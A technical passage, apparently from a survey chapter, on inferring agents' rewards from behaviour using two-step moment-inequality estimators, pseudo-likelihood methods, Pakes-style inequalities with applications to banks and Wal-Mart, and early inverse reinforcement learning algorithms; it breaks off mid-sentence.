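Srisuma outlines how to extend the method to more than two actions. If the actions have a natural order, such as buying zero, one, two or three buses, and higher shocks lead to larger purchases, the policy has three boundaries in each state. The observer moves one boundary at a time, holding the others fixed. Moving all three together could fail for the same reason as adding a constant, because a gain at one boundary could offset a loss at another. If the actions have no natural order, the Hotz–Miller inversion gives a point with one coordinate for each action except a reference action, and the observer has to move that point in every direction. Srisuma doesn't give a formal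 proof for this case.

The method doesn't extend to continuous actions, because a company that can invest any amount has no finite list of boundaries. To keep all the information in its behaviour, the observer would have to change the investment separately at each value of the shock, in each state. Srisuma calls this clearly impractical. A few well-chosen directions may be enough when the reward has only a few parameters, but he leaves open how to find them in general.

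The most informative alternative for testing a wrong θ is the policy that would be best under that θ. The shopkeeper's best policy under θ = 1.5 multiplies every order by 1.5 and gives a gap of −0.25, the largest possible violation. However, finding this policy means solving the agent's problem again for every candidate θ, which the two-step method was designed to avoid. Some inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do search for such policies.

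### Estimating a set does not avoid the problem

Srisuma notes that estimating a set of values for θ, instead of a single value, is also vulnerable to weak alternative policies, because it uses only the chosen inequalities.

If the observer adds constants to the shopkeeper's orders, the estimated set contains every possible θ. For the two firms, the estimated range for θ₁ narrows to 0.2 as the data accumulate, but θ₂ can still take any positive value. Both sets contain the true parameter values, but the observer could wrongly conclude that the firms' behaviour is uninformative about how much their costs vary.

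The size of the set depends heavily on which alternative policies are chosen. Suppose the observer has unlimited data, knows that θ₁ is 0.2 and looks only at periods when x = 2. With all the inequalities, he could work out that θ₂ is exactly 0.2. Each of the shorter lists below leaves a wider range of possible values for θ₂.

| Alternatives to the firm's observed output | Values of θ₂ that pass |
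|---|---|
| Add or subtract any amount | All positive values |
| Multiply by 0.95 and by 1.05 | Up to 0.427 |
| Multiply by 0.99 and by 1.01 | 0.155 to 0.245 |
| Make the response to cost shocks 5 percent weaker and 5 percent stronger | 0.195 to 0.205 |

The first list is the least informative even though it contains infinitely many alternatives, while the last contains only two. Adding more alternatives of the same kind may therefore not help, although Aguirregabiria and colleagues attribute the lack of point identification in most applications to short lists. Whether the alternatives change the part of behaviour that depends on the unknown parameter can matter more than how many there are.

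## Flat criteria in finite samples and the choice of alternatives

The observer learns nothing about θ by adding a constant to the shopkeeper's orders, however much data he has. Even when the alternatives do identify the reward, the criterion may barely rise as θ moves away from the truth. Small errors in the estimated values can then move the criterion's minimum a long way in a data set of ordinary size, although more data eventually solves this problem.

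### Why the criterion is flat near the truth

An agent whose policy is already close to the best one gains little from improving it. Suppose the shopkeeper's true θ is 1, his shock has variance one, and the observer is testing θ = 1.1. If θ were 1.1, the observed orders would be worth 1.20 and the best possible orders 1.21. To reject a 10 percent error in θ, the observer has to detect a gain of less than 1 percent in the payoff.

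More generally, let θ be 1 + e and let the alternative multiply every order by 1 + t. The gap is t² − 2et. It is negative only when t lies between 0 and 2e, and it never falls below −e². A small error in θ therefore causes small violations, and few multipliers reveal them. If the multipliers have density f near one, the criterion is approximately

$$Q(e) = f\int_0^{2|e|} t^2\,(2|e|-t)^2\,dt = \tfrac{16}{15}\,f\,|e|^5.$$

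Halving the error e divides the criterion Q by 32. The multipliers in Srisuma's simulations had a density of about 0.56 at one, which gives Q ≈ 0.6|e|⁵. If errors in the simulated values add a slope of 0.0001 to this criterion, its minimum moves by about 0.08. The same slope would move the minimum of e² by 0.00005. The usual normal approximation relies on the criterion's curvature at the truth, which is zero in this example, so it doesn't apply.

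A short list of multipliers leaves the criterion completely flat over a range of θ. If the observer tries only 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10, every θ from 0.975 to 1.025 satisfies all four inequalities.

Choices respond to θ much more strongly than values do. For the two-age machine with logit shocks, the observer could reject a replacement cost of 6.24 because changing one cutoff raised the manager's value by 0.06. Her total value under that cost is about −34, so the gain is less than 0.2 percent. But a manager with that cost should replace 23 percent of her old machines, and the observed manager replaced 40 percent. The difference is therefore much larger for an estimator that compares predicted choices with observed ones.

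### Two simulated industries

Granja and Forte compared the inequality estimator with estimators of their own in two simulated industries. For each industry they generated 500 data sets, covering 100 markets over 40 periods.

The three-firm industry resembles the one that Bajari and colleagues simulated. Firms invest to raise their quality, which has 39 levels, and investment costs 1 per unit with no private shock. The five-firm industry follows Hashmi and van Biesebroeck's model of innovation by car makers, with entry and exit added. It has 15 quality levels, and investing x costs θ₁x + θ₂x² + θ₃xν, where ν is a standard normal private shock.

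Granja and Forte created alternative policies in three ways:

- Additive: they added random numbers to the estimated investment and to the estimated probabilities of entering and staying in the market.
- Multiplicative: they multiplied each of these by 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 or 1.10.
- Redrawn: they drew new coefficients for the estimated policies from the sampling distribution of those coefficients. This gives policies that the data can barely distinguish from the estimated one.

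They used as many inequalities as there were distinct states in the data, and valued each policy with 250 simulated paths of 150 periods each. The table shows average estimates, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows results from their own "recursive" estimators.

| Parameter | Truth | Additive | Multiplicative | Redrawn | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms: investment cost | 1 | 0.63 (0.03) | 0.54 (0.06) | −4.21 (2.37) | 1.00 (0.01) |
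| Three firms: highest entry cost | 30 | 33.7 (136.5) | 27.1 (13.4) | 1,196 (4,954) | 32.3 (3.8) |
| Five firms: θ₁ | 2.63 | −4.97 (0.36) | −5.00 (0.00) | −4.83 (1.07) | 2.92 (0.26) |
| Five firms: θ₂ | 1.62 | −5.00 (0.00) | −4.76 (0.98) | 2.75 (2.53) | 1.60 (0.07) |
| Five firms: θ₃ | 0.51 | 9.32 (2.42) | 8.73 (3.26) | 0.23 (1.42) | 0.55 (0.02) |
| Five firms: mean entry cost | 11 | 19.0 (1.6) | 17.5 (2.2) | 14.3 (1.6) | 10.4 (0.8) |

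With three firms, the additive and multiplicative versions underestimate the investment cost by 37 and 46 percent. The redrawn version gives it the wrong sign, implying that firms earn money by investing. With five firms, all three versions fail on the investment costs. The redrawn version was the worst with three firms but comes closest to the true entry cost with five, so these results don't show which kind of alternative is best in general.

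The recursive estimators do much better, although their average estimate of θ₁ is 11 percent too high. The test suits them because both industries satisfy their assumptions. Bajari and colleagues recovered the investment cost almost exactly with the inequality estimator in their own simulations. Granja and Forte changed several features of that industry, including the parameter values and the entry rules, and it isn't clear which change made the estimator fail. They also used fewer simulated paths, but report that adding more did not seem to improve accuracy.

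### What might explain the failures

Granja and Forte attribute the failures with five firms to a nearly flat criterion, although they don't plot it. But the multiplicative version's estimate of θ₁ was −5.00, the edge of the range they searched, in essentially every data set. Flatness alone would scatter the estimates, so something must have tilted the criterion in the same direction each time. With three firms, the additive estimates of the investment cost cluster tightly around a value 14 standard deviations below the truth, which also points to a systematic error.

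One possible cause is the first step, where the formula for investment in the five-firm industry includes only the number of rivals, their mean and maximum quality, and the firm's rank among them. If firms respond to other details, the estimated policy may not be optimal under any θ, and some inequalities will then fail even at the true θ.

The alternatives may also have combined too many changes. Each one altered investment, entry and exit together, so the loss from a bad change to exit could outweigh the gain from a good change to investment. For example, multiplying the shopkeeper's orders by 1.2 would gain him 0.16 if θ were 1.5. If the same alternative also made him close on some profitable days, and this lost him 0.20 on average, he would lose 0.04 overall and the observer could no longer reject θ = 1.5.

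The additive version also has the weakness seen in the shopkeeper example. θ₃ measures how much costs vary, so when investment rises by a constant, θ₃ affects the comparison only indirectly, for example because the extra investment takes the firm to different states later.

### Estimators that need no chosen alternatives

Several estimators keep the first step but replace the list of alternatives with a prediction of what the agent should do. Like the inequality estimator, they use the estimated policies to value future states and assume that the data come from a single equilibrium.

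Srisuma proposed matching the whole distribution of actions. For each candidate θ, the observer draws many private shocks from their assumed distribution and finds the agent's best action for each. This gives a predicted distribution of actions in every state. The observer then chooses the θ that minimises the squared distance between the predicted and observed distributions.

With this method, the observer must still choose how much weight to give each action, but weights that cover every action the agent might take lose no information. This is because Srisuma proves that if two values of θ imply different best policies, they also imply different distributions of actions. The proof covers discrete choices with additive shocks, and ordered or continuous actions that rise with a single shock. It also assumes that the best action is unique for almost every shock.

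The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the observer has to find the best action for every simulated shock, in every state, at every candidate θ. The simulated distribution also moves in small jumps as θ changes, which makes the search harder. To keep simulation error negligible, the number of simulated shocks has to grow faster than the number of observations.

Granja and Forte avoid most of this work when investment costs have a private shock. If a firm invests a positive amount, its marginal cost must equal the discounted marginal benefit B(s,x) of a better position next period. In the five-firm industry, this means

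$$\theta_1 + 2\theta_2x + \theta_3\nu = B(s,x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nu = \frac{B(s,x)-\theta_1-2\theta_2x}{\theta_3}.$$

Each observed investment therefore implies one value of the shock, and the observer can calculate how likely that value is. Suppose a firm invests 1 unit when the marginal benefit is 6. At the true parameters, the shock must have been about 0.25, which is a plausible value. If θ₁ were −5 and nothing else changed, the shock would have to be about 15 standard deviations above its mean. In practice the marginal benefit also depends on θ, but the example shows why the likelihood can rule out a value that satisfies the inequalities.

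The observer multiplies the density of the implied shock by |∂ν/∂x| to get the density of investment. If a firm invests nothing, the observer learns only that its shock was above some threshold, and so uses the probability of exceeding that threshold instead. Combining these terms with the probabilities of the observed entries and exits gives a *pseudo-likelihood*, so called because the continuation values come from the estimated policies and not from solving the model.

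The calculation takes little computation because the continuation values solve a system of linear equations whose matrix doesn't depend on θ, so the observer factorises the matrix once and reuses the factors for each θ. Symmetry between the firms also cuts the number of states in the five-firm industry from 1,048,576 to 62,016.

In return, the method assumes a known shock distribution, one continuous decision per firm, and investment that always falls as the cost shock rises. A firm's actions also must not directly affect its rivals' next states. This condition rules out price competition for customers who are slow to switch, because each firm's price changes every firm's market share. In the three-firm industry, where investment has no shock, Granja and Forte instead solved for the best investment in each state and minimised the squared differences between predicted and observed decisions.

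For discrete choices, Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe two similar approaches. Both calculate the best-response probabilities Ψ(P̂,θ), the choice probabilities that would be optimal under θ if everyone later followed the estimated probabilities P̂. For example, at a replacement cost of 6.24, Ψ is about 0.05 for new machines and 0.23 for old ones, while P̂ is 0.10 and 0.40.

The pseudo-likelihood approach picks the θ under which Ψ makes the observed choices most likely. Once the observer has the future values, this is usually no harder than fitting an ordinary logit model. With a single agent, it is as precise in large samples as full maximum likelihood, because small errors in P̂ have no first-order effect on Ψ at the truth. In games, these errors do have a first-order effect, because a firm's best response depends directly on what its rivals do, so the approach is less precise than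 full maximum likelihood.

*Asymptotic least squares* minimises a weighted sum of squares and cross-products of the differences P̂ − Ψ(P̂,θ). Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler found the weights that make it as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples, even in games. These weights depend on how noisy each estimated probability is and on how errors in P̂ affect Ψ. To calculate them, the observer needs the derivatives of Ψ with respect to every choice probability, which form a very large matrix when there are many firms and states.

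Some models don't require future values. Replacing the machine next period gives the manager a new one whether she keeps or replaces the current one today, so both choices can lead to the same state two periods later. Economists call this *finite dependence*. The difference in value between today's actions then depends only on payoffs and choice probabilities in the next few periods. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that the observer can also use next period's actual outcome instead of the expected one, since the errors average out. The computation needed for this last step doesn't grow with the number of states.

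If there are too many states for exact calculations, the observer can simulate future values without using inequalities. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that forward simulation works with any of these estimators. In some methods based on equations, including the one by Hotz, Miller and colleagues, simulation errors enter additively and average out, so the estimates converge on the true values even with a fixed number of simulated paths per observation.

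### Correcting errors from the first step

An estimator that doesn't use inequalities is still affected by errors in the estimated policies. When Granja and Forte repeated the five-firm test of their own estimator with the true policies, the average estimate of θ₁ fell from 2.92 to 2.64, and the average estimate of every parameter was within 0.6 percent of its true value. They didn't repeat the test for the inequality estimators, so it remains unclear how much of those estimators' failures came from errors in the estimated policies.

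In games, the number of state variables grows with the number of firms, so each state has few observations. As a remedy, Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe using the estimated θ to predict new choice probabilities, estimating θ again from those, and repeating. This reduces the bias when there is one agent, but in games it can increase the bias and may even converge to the wrong θ.

Semenova (2018), in *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice*, develops a different remedy for the inequalities themselves. She considers problems with many state variables, such as a bus engine whose future mileage depends on traffic and weather. Machine-learning methods can handle these variables, but they simplify their estimates to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting bias carries over into the inequalities.

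Semenova adds a correction to each estimated value so that small first-step errors have no first-order effect on the sum, a property called *Neyman orthogonality*. She derives the correction from the recursive equation for a policy's value by working out how that value responds to small changes in the choice and transition probabilities.

A firm that earns 1 in every period it survives shows how this type of correction works. If β is 0.9 and the true survival probability is 0.90, the firm is worth 5.26. A first-step estimate of 0.92 gives 5.81, which is 10 percent too high. Suppose 90 percent of firms survive in a second sample. The first estimate overstates next period's discounted value by 0.9 × 0.02 × 5.81, or about 0.105, in every period. Over the firm's 5.81 expected discounted periods, this adds up to 0.61. Subtracting it gives 5.21, which is about 1 percent too low.

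If there were only one state, the observer could use the survival rate in the second sample. He can't estimate each rate accurately when there are thousands of states, but the correction only requires an average across them. Semenova also uses different observations for the two steps, so the correction doesn't reuse the errors it is meant to remove.

Her estimate of the set of possible θ converges as fast as it would if the observer knew the true policy and transition probabilities. This result depends on logit shocks and a sufficiently accurate first step, and it takes the alternatives as given. She leaves the best choice of alternatives to future research. If the only alternatives add constants to the shopkeeper's orders, even a perfect correction would leave every θ in the set.

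### Checks before trusting an estimate

An analyst can start by plotting the criterion against each parameter, minimising over all the others again at each value, because holding them fixed can hide a flat direction. In the shopkeeper example with an unknown average order, multiplying the orders tests only whether θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. The criterion therefore rises if either parameter changes alone, but stays at zero if one rises and the other falls by the same amount. The plot should also show whether the minimum lies at the edge of the search range. In the five-firm industry, the standard deviations of 0.00 arose because the search kept stopping at the same limit, so they are not evidence of precision.

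When payoffs are linear in θ, the analyst can also examine the linear equations that the perturbations give. These may be nearly redundant even if they identify every parameter. In the same shopkeeper example, the direction 1 + 1.05ε gives a second equation, θ₁ + 1.05θ₂ = 2.05. The two equations identify both parameters, but an error of 0.01 in one of them changes θ₂ by 0.2. If the second equation comes from adding a constant instead, the same error changes θ₂ by only 0.01.

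The analyst can put the coefficients of these equations in a matrix and calculate its smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations are to being redundant. A value of zero means that some combination of parameters is not identified to first order, and a small value means that the estimates will be very sensitive to error. The coefficients are estimates, so the analyst should recalculate this value on resampled data. Srisuma's estimator needs a similar condition, that no small change in θ leaves the predicted distribution of actions the same to first order.

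Comparing classes of alternatives is also useful, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the estimates are right. With three firms, the additive and multiplicative estimates of the investment cost were close, at 0.63 and 0.54, but both were far too low. With five firms, both classes gave an impossible θ₁ of about −5. A stronger test is to compare the inequality estimates with those from a method that predicts choices directly.

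Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that adding inequalities can narrow the identified set but make the estimates noisier. A selective list can also hide faults in the model, so analysts should report the results from every class they tried.

The most direct check is to simulate data from a known reward. The analyst picks plausible parameters, solves the model for them, generates data sets as large as the real one and applies the whole procedure to each. If the estimates are far from the known parameters, he can repeat the test with the true policies to see whether the first step is responsible. If they are still far off, he can try other alternatives and more simulated paths. The check requires solving the model at least once, so for a large industry he may have to use a version with fewer firms or quality levels.

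## Moment inequalities that leave part of the model unspecified

To simulate an alternative policy, the observer has to assume a distribution for the private shocks and estimate the agent's policy in every state. Often he has little basis for either. For example, a bank deciding how many cash machines to install has unpublished forecasts of its rivals' plans, and its costs may differ from theirs for unrecorded reasons. In *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2011) showed how to use counterfactual inequalities without specifying what the agent knew or assuming a formula for the distribution of its shocks.

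### Comparing choices on average

The method compares each observed choice with a feasible alternative. Given what the agent knew at the time, it expected its choice to give at least as high a payoff as the alternative. It may have been wrong on any one occasion, but if its expectations were right on average, the actual payoff from its choice minus that from the alternative should average at least zero. The observer writes this difference as a function of θ, averages it over observations, and keeps every θ for which none of the averages is negative.

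For example, suppose four people each own a launderette, and a washing machine costs θ a year. The table gives invented figures, in thousands of dollars, for what each owner's last machine earned in a year and what one more would have earned.

| Launderette | Last machine installed | One more machine |
|---|---|---|
| A (near a university) | 12 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C (near a university) | 10 | 7 |
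| D | 11 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 7 |

Each owner must have expected the last machine to earn at least θ and an additional one to earn at most θ. Taken separately, the figures contradict each other, because A's imply that θ is at least 9 and B's imply that it is at most 7. But B's owner may have had an unforeseeable bad year. The averaged figures imply that θ is between 7 and 10.

The observer can narrow this range by averaging over groups. The owners knew whether they were near a university. Averaging over the two launderettes near one gives a θ between 8 and 11, and averaging over the other two gives a θ between 6 and 9, so θ must be between 8 and 9. More generally, he can multiply each difference by any nonnegative weight h(x), as long as the owner knew x when she chose. He can't single out the launderettes that did badly, because their owners didn't know in advance that they would. For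 example, using B alone would give an upper limit of 7 that only reflects bad luck.

The observer also has to work out what the alternative would have earned. This can be hard: an extra cash machine, for example, may lead banks to change their interest rates, and he then has to calculate the new ones. If he can only find a lower bound on the alternative's payoff, he can use that instead, since it makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

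### What the agent knew and the observer doesn't

Let Δr(θ) be the observer's calculation of how much more the choice paid than the alternative, and let Δπ be the true difference. Then

$$\Delta\pi = \Delta r(\theta) + e + \nu.$$

The error e contains everything the agent did not foresee, along with mistakes in the observer's measurements. It averages zero whatever the agent knew, so it disappears from the average. The term ν is a payoff difference that the agent knew about and the observer doesn't, like the private shocks in the machine example. Averaging with weights h gives

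$$E[h\,\Delta r(\theta)] = E[h\,\Delta\pi] - E[h\,\nu].$$

The first term on the right is at least zero because the agent chose well. The inequality the observer needs therefore holds if E[hν] is zero or negative, which is the main condition that Pakes and colleagues add. This condition can easily fail because of what economists call *selection*. Agents tend to choose an action when its hidden advantages are large, so ν tends to be positive for chosen actions, even if it averages zero over all available actions.

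Suppose two shoppers each drive past a nearby supermarket to a cheaper one. One drives an extra hour a month and saves $8, so she values an hour of her time at $8 at most. The other drives an extra 15 minutes and saves $6, so he values an hour at $24 at most. Their true values are $6 and $22 an hour, which average $14. If an observer divides their total savings by their total extra time, he gets an upper limit of $11.20, which is below the true average. The first shopper gets four times the weight in this calculation because she drives four times as long, and she drives longer because she minds it less. If the observer instead divides each shopper's saving by that shopper's own extra time and then averages the results, he gets a valid limit of $16.

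*Alternative Models for Moment Inequalities* (Pakes, 2010) describes a thesis by Michael Katz in which this correction made a large difference. Katz studied the shopping trips of about 1,300 families in and around Massachusetts. He compared each trip with buying the same basket of goods at a different store, so he didn't need to know how much each family liked the goods. The median value of time was about $4 an hour when he assumed no hidden differences in how people value their time, and $16 to $18 when he allowed for them, which is close to the local median wage of $17. He also tried a standard model of choice, which gave $240 an hour. For that model, he had to limit shoppers to ten typical baskets per store and assume that they knew every price before setting out.

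### Removing the hidden part

Sometimes the observer can combine comparisons so that the hidden part cancels. Pakes and colleagues give the example of two patients with the same condition who chose different hospitals. The observer can't measure how well each hospital treats that condition. Suppose that if the patients swapped hospitals, together they would save $100 but travel 10 miles further. If quality depends only on the hospital and the condition, it cancels from the sum, because the same two hospitals would still treat the same condition. Neither patient preferred the other hospital, so a mile of travel must cost them at least $10. An observer can do the same with a firm that entered a market and one that stayed out, to remove a market-wide cost that both firms knew. If the two firms had different information, however, this needs further assumptions, because one firm's decision may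 be related to the other's forecasting error.

Another way is to consider the same change for everyone. Suppose each launderette owner's cost per machine is θ plus a personal amount η that only she knows and that averages zero across owners. If the observer compares each owner's choice with having one more machine, η enters every comparison once and with the same sign, so it averages out however many machines the owners chose.

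Removing a machine is harder to use as a counterfactual, because some owners may have none to remove. Suppose four owners have costs per machine of 5, 7, 9 and 11, an average of 8. In every launderette the first machine earns 9.5, the second 7.5, the third 5.5 and the fourth 3.5. The owners therefore install three, two, one and no machines. The last machine installed by each of the first three owners earns 7.5 on average. An observer who used only these three owners would wrongly conclude that the average cost across all four is at most 7.5, because the owner with the highest cost is left out.

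He can correct this if costs are spread symmetrically around their average θ. The missing owner's cost is then as far above θ as the lowest cost is below it. The owner with the lowest cost didn't install a fourth machine, so her cost is at least 3.5 and is below θ by at most θ − 3.5. The costs of the three owners with machines therefore add up to at least 3θ − (θ − 3.5). Their last machines earned 22.5 in total, which must cover those costs, so

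$$22.5 \geq 2\theta + 3.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta \leq 9.5.$$

Adding a machine to every launderette gives a lower limit of 6.5, so the range now contains the true average.

Pakes and colleagues applied this reasoning to 291 banks in Massachusetts in 2002, using Ishii's estimates of how each bank's revenue would change with one cash machine more or fewer. They estimated that the average cost of a machine was between $24,452 and about $26,600, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about $20,500 to $30,400. Without the correction for banks that had no machines, the upper limit was $25,283. Considering alternatives with two machines more or fewer did not change the range, as expected if each extra machine adds less profit than the one before.

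A standard model in which banks make no forecasting errors could not fit the data. According to the revenue data, another machine would have earned some banks more than their last one did, so no single cost per machine can explain why they installed the last one but not another.

### Swapping the opening dates of Wal-Mart stores

Wal-Mart expanded outwards from Arkansas, almost always opening stores near ones it already had. Stores close together are easier to supply from one distribution centre, but they take customers from each other. In *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density*, Holmes (2008) inferred from the sales Wal-Mart was willing to lose how much it valued having stores near a distribution centre.

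Thousands of stores can be opened in far too many different orders to find the best one. Holmes instead swapped the opening dates of two stores at a time and left everything else unchanged, including the number of stores opened each year and the distribution centres. He used sales estimates for the 3,176 stores open in the contiguous United States at the end of 2005 to estimate where people shop, and census data to work out sales in earlier years. He also made the model match Wal-Mart's statement that new stores reduced the sales of existing ones by about 1 percent a year.

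One group of swaps spreads the stores out. Each swap delays a store in a state where Wal-Mart had been for at least ten years, and brings forward a store in a state that it had only recently entered. On average, these swaps would have raised profits, before distribution costs, by $3.8 million. They would also have added 1,740 mile-years, where one mile-year is a mile of distance between a store and its distribution centre for one year. Both figures are discounted. Wal-Mart didn't spread its stores out in this way, so a mile-year must have cost it at least

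$$\$3{,}800{,}000 / 1{,}740 \approx \$2{,}180.$$

Another group of swaps packs the stores closer together. These would have lowered profits by $4.8 million and saved 1,201 mile-years, so a mile-year can't have cost more than about $4,000.

This calculation ignores any other reason Wal-Mart may have had for avoiding cities, such as a weaker fit with its large roadside stores. Holmes therefore added swaps between stores in the same state but in places with different population densities. These swaps hardly affect distances, so they help separate the cost of distance from the cost of being in a city. With all 56 inequalities and openings after 1990, a mile-year cost between $1,780 and $5,190. The range is wider than before because the cost of being in a city can now explain part of Wal-Mart's behaviour. In the published version, which has the same title, Holmes (2011) narrowed the range to a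 small interval around $3,500.

Trucking explains only part of this. Holmes was told that a truck costs about $1.20 a mile, so a daily round trip costs roughly $880 a year for each mile of distance, or half his lower limit. He suggests that much of the rest is the value of restocking quickly. As a check, he looked at when Wal-Mart opened distribution centres. A new centre saved 5,809 mile-years on average in its first year, and he put its fixed cost very roughly at $18 million a year. That implies about $3,100 per mile-year, which agrees with the other estimate even though it comes from a different decision.

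Holmes allows only for errors in measuring wages and land prices. If Wal-Mart opened a store early because it knew something about the site that the model leaves out, such as a temporary tax break, the averages could be biased in the same way as the launderette owners' costs.

### Changing one year's decision

In many dynamic problems, the observer can avoid simulation by changing one decision and keeping every later action as recorded. Suppose the payoff r depends on this year's action and last year's. Let a₋₁, a₀ and a₁ be the actions taken last year, this year and next year, and replace a₀ with a₀′. Pakes and colleagues show that the condition is then

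$$E\big[r(a_0,a_{-1}) - r(a_0',a_{-1}) + \beta\{r(a_1,a_0) - r(a_1,a_0')\}\big] \geq 0.$$

Everything after next year cancels. The one-step deviations described earlier return to the agent's policy, which may lead to different actions in later years. This alternative instead copies the actions the agent took, so the observer doesn't need to estimate the policy.

For example, suppose a firm has to pay F to start exporting to a country, and again if it stops and restarts. The discount factor is 0.9. One firm starts this year, expects to earn $30,000 from exporting before paying F, and is sure that it will export next year too. If it had waited a year, it would have saved 0.1F and lost the $30,000, so F is at most $300,000. Another firm keeps exporting through a year in which it expects to lose $45,000. If it had paused, it would have had to pay F next year, which is worth 0.9F today, so F is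 at least $50,000. Real firms don't know for certain whether they will export next year, so the observer has to include the firms that later stopped. Leaving them out would select on something the firms did not know when they chose.

Morales, Sheu and Zahler (2019) used moment inequalities to study exporters whose cost of entering a country can depend on where they already sell. A firm choosing among only 20 countries has more than a million combinations of them to export to each year, so solving its whole problem is impractical, but comparing two options is easy.

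The condition above assumes that the firm knew nothing relevant that the observer doesn't know. The machine manager's private shocks violate this assumption, because she may keep an old machine when repairs are unusually cheap. Pakes and colleagues note that allowing for such shocks would require restricting their distribution, though not necessarily specifying a formula for it.

### Confidence sets when some inequalities may not bind

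The limits on θ are sample averages, so they contain error, and using the tightest of many limits introduces bias. Suppose ten upper limits all have a true value of $10,000 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $1,000. The lowest estimate will be about $8,500 on average. The highest lower limit tends to be too high for the same reason, so it can exceed the lowest upper limit even if the model is correct. When that happens, the estimator returns a single θ.

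This happened in Katz's study, which used more than a hundred inequalities, but tests showed that sampling error could explain it. It also happened with the banks when Pakes and colleagues added weights for population, the number of rival banks and the number of branches. In that case, the test rejected the model, perhaps because banks' hidden costs are related to one of those variables.

To build a confidence set, the observer can again test each θ separately. This time he divides each average by its standard error before adding up the squared violations. He finds the critical value by simulating how large the total could be by chance if θ were true, rather than by using subsamples.

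The critical value depends on which inequalities *bind*, that is, have a true average of exactly zero. An inequality that holds by a wide margin will almost never fail in a sample, so it adds nothing to the total. With two inequalities whose errors are independent and normal, the 95 percent critical value is 4.23 if both bind and 2.71 if only one does. Assuming that both bind is safe but can make the confidence set too wide. Wrongly assuming that one holds by a wide margin makes the set miss the true θ too often.

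The observer doesn't know which inequalities bind, but he can get some indication from the data. In one method that Pakes and colleagues tested, he leaves an inequality out of the simulation if its average is more than about two standard errors above zero. The exact threshold rises very slowly with the sample size. In another method, he keeps every inequality but raises its simulated average according to how much slack it has in the data.

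Testing every θ requires a lot of computation when there are many parameters. Pakes and colleagues proposed a quicker method that finds the ends of the range for one parameter and simulates only small movements around them. They tested it on artificial data based on the banks, in which the cost of a machine depends on how many the bank already has. The true range for the first machine's cost was $13,876 to $15,688. Their intervals averaged $12,754 to $16,968, while the narrowest from the methods that test every θ ran from $8,339 to $19,230. Those methods kept many pairs of parameter values in which one was too high and the other too low, so the range for each parameter alone was wide.

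The quicker method assumes that the identified set isn't too small. When Pakes and colleagues added inequalities that almost determined one of the parameters, the share of intervals that covered the true range fell below 65 percent, well short of the intended 95 percent.

### What the observer gives up

Moment inequalities require weaker assumptions about shocks and beliefs than the two-step method, but they usually give a range instead of a single value. The weaker assumptions can be worth the loss of precision. In simulations by Pakes, the inequality estimator performed well even when its assumptions failed, while a competing method that assumes a distribution for the shocks was sensitive to errors in that distribution.

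Leaving part of the model unspecified limits prediction more. Suppose a city offers launderette owners $1,000 a year for each machine. An observer who knows that the average cost is between $8,000 and $9,000 still can't say how many machines they will add. That depends on how many owners were close to installing another one, which depends on how their costs are spread around the average, and the observer left that spread unspecified.

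Holmes faced a similar limit. His estimates imply that forcing Wal-Mart to space out its stores would raise its costs, but he could not calculate the rule's full effect because Wal-Mart would probably also have moved its distribution centres. When several firms interact, predicting the effect of a change also requires knowing how they would respond to each other. Pakes (2008), in *Theory and Empirical Work on Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, points out that past data give no direct evidence on which equilibrium they would reach after the change. This problem also affects predictions from fully specified models.

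An observer can use both approaches. Pakes and colleagues suggest using the inequalities to check the results of more demanding methods, or to find good starting values for them. If the cost of a machine estimated with a fully specified model falls well outside the range that the inequalities allow, one of the model's additional assumptions is a likely cause.

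## Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms that compute their own alternatives

Holmes decided for himself which Wal-Mart stores to swap, and users of the two-step estimator often draw their alternative policies at random. Many early IRL algorithms instead compute the alternatives. For each candidate reward, a program finds the policy that would be best under it, and the observer checks whether the agent's actual behaviour performs as well under that reward.

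### Picking one reward from the cone

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes finitely many states and actions, so it can check every one-step deviation without searching for alternatives. But a whole cone of rewards passes this check. According to IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers get a single answer by adding a second objective, which has varied by application.

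Ng and Russell's objective was a margin. Let L(s,a) again be the loss from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the observed policy. The program solves

$$\max_r \; \sum_s \min_{a \neq a_{obs}(s)} L(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum |r| \quad \text{subject to } L \geq 0 \text{ and } |r| \leq r_{max}.$$

The first term adds up how much the agent would lose in each state by taking the second-best action. The bound r_max is necessary because doubling the reward doubles every loss. The penalty λ favours small rewards, especially ones that are zero in most states. The objective and the constraints can be written in linear form, so the problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly.

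The machine with two ages and no shocks shows how much the second objective matters. Its payoffs depend on the action, but the same rule applies. With β = 0.9, the manager loses (R − μ)/1.9 by replacing a new machine and (2.9μ − R)/1.9 by keeping an old one. These losses sum to μ, so the margin doesn't depend on R. The penalty therefore makes R as small as possible, and the programme returns R = μ, which is on the edge of the identified set. If λ is above 0.2, it returns zero for both costs. An observer who maximised the smaller of the two losses instead would get R = 1.95μ. All three answers fit the log equally well.

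Looking for a large margin would make sense if agents usually had a strong preference for their best action over their second-best. The penalty also amounts to an assumption about the reward. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed the margin algorithm returns the most probable reward for an observer whose prior beliefs about the reward follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

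With continuous states there are infinitely many conditions. According to slides from Brown University, the second algorithm handles this by sampling some of the conditions, writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features, and penalising violations instead of forbidding them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the third algorithm is for an observer who has only recorded trajectories, not the full policy. The Brown slides call it impractical but an important first step.

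### Apprenticeship learning

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) developed that step into a practical method. It assumes that the reward is w·φ(s), where φ is a list of known features and w is a list of unknown weights. The value of a policy π is then w·f(π), where f(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature. For the machine, these totals are the expected discounted sum of its ages in the periods when the manager keeps it and the expected discounted number of replacements. They do not depend on w, which is also why the two-step estimator needs to simulate each policy only once.

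The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats these steps:

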